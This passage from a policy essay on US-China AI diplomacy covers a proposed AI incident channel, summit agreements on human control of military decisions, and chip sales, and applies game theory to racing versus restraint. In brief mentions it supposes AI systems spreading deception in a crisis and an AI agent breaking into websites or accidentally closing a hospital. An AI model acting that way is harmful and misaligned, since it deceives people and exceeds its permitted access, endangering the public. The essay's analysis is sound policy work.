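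The incident channel could prevent governments from mistaking a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell the two apart. Her concern is no longer hypothetical. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could itself spread deception in a crisis, including on behalf of third parties.

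*US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, describes what the two countries still had to do to set up the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

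Setting up the channel is cheap talk in the game-theory sense, but a government that used it to report an embarrassing failure before its rival discovered it would give up some prestige and perhaps some secrets. A few honest reports would make later ones more believable. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the rival would still need its own evidence.

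Trump weakened the September agreement on 29 September, four days after the White House announced it, by speaking against governing AI together with Xi. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had already said, around the time of the summit, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A hotline for accidents does not require the two countries to govern AI together, so he did not strictly contradict himself. But Beijing could reasonably conclude that the dialogue would not lead to limits on American AI while he was president.

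### The exchange due by November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected.

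When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for better communication on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

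The leaders therefore exchanged views on AI by November, but it is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. By late November neither government seems to have announced a separate session, a list of participants or a working incident channel. Officials may have met quietly. However, the same two governments also created a Board of Trade this year, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry publicly reported its first meeting, held by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In 1963 the US-Soviet hotline was working ten weeks after the two sides signed the agreement, although they knew exactly what they were building.

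The agreement on human involvement extends the one that Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons, but a rival could hardly verify compliance. A state could meet the wording by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Human control also would not rule out a strategic monopoly, since a human could give the order to disarm a rival.

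Fudan University considers chip sales the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. This is plausible, because a state seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. In May Reuters reported that Washington had approved about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But the offer did little to reassure China, because American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese fear tampering. By November Bessent was reporting few orders.

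### Exploitation, concealment and voters

People who favour a race object that a moderate state falls behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They reject this view, partly because a state can influence whether its opponent races.

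Moving in small steps also limits what a state loses if its rival doesn't reciprocate. The exact numbers aren't meant to carry much weight, but taken literally, a state that holds back completely while its rival races ends up 2 points worse off than if both had raced. If it divides its restraint into ten equal steps and stops when the rival fails to match the first, it loses only 0.2 points. Kennedy's pledge worked in roughly this way, since he could have resumed testing if the Soviets had.

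This answer works much better early in AI development than late. If AI systems began to improve their successors rapidly, one step might matter more than all the others combined, and a state could not safely wait to see whether its rival matched it. Governments that want to test each other's intentions with modest concessions have good reason to do so while they could still recover from a mistake.

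Concealment is harder to address. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Because the treaty had no inspections, a state that meant to cheat could sign it, give up nothing and make other states less wary. An AI power could likewise publish a limit or join a shared laboratory while secretly continuing its bid. Inspections would make cheating harder, but nobody can inspect a site they don't know about. A rival that sees such signals should therefore lower its estimate of the likelihood of a bid without dropping its guard entirely, and keep its own spies and nuclear forces in good order.

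Domestic politics can also undo a signal. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate for his treaty and won by 80 votes to 19, but only after promising senators a vigorous programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric ones. Those promises must have made the treaty less reassuring to Moscow. An American president today might have to promise more chips and fewer exports to win support for a limit on automated research. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations allow.

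American voters may be less of an obstacle than this suggests, because a large majority in a Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails on AI. But people who want guardrails at home could still oppose any concession to China.

A leader can signal moderation without always speaking gently. Sixteen days after the American University speech, Kennedy told a crowd in West Berlin that anyone who thought the West could work with the Communists should come and see the city. The Soviet government still signed the test ban treaty. Khrushchev could check for himself that the Americans had not resumed atmospheric tests, but Beijing has nothing comparable to check when an American president changes his tone on AI.
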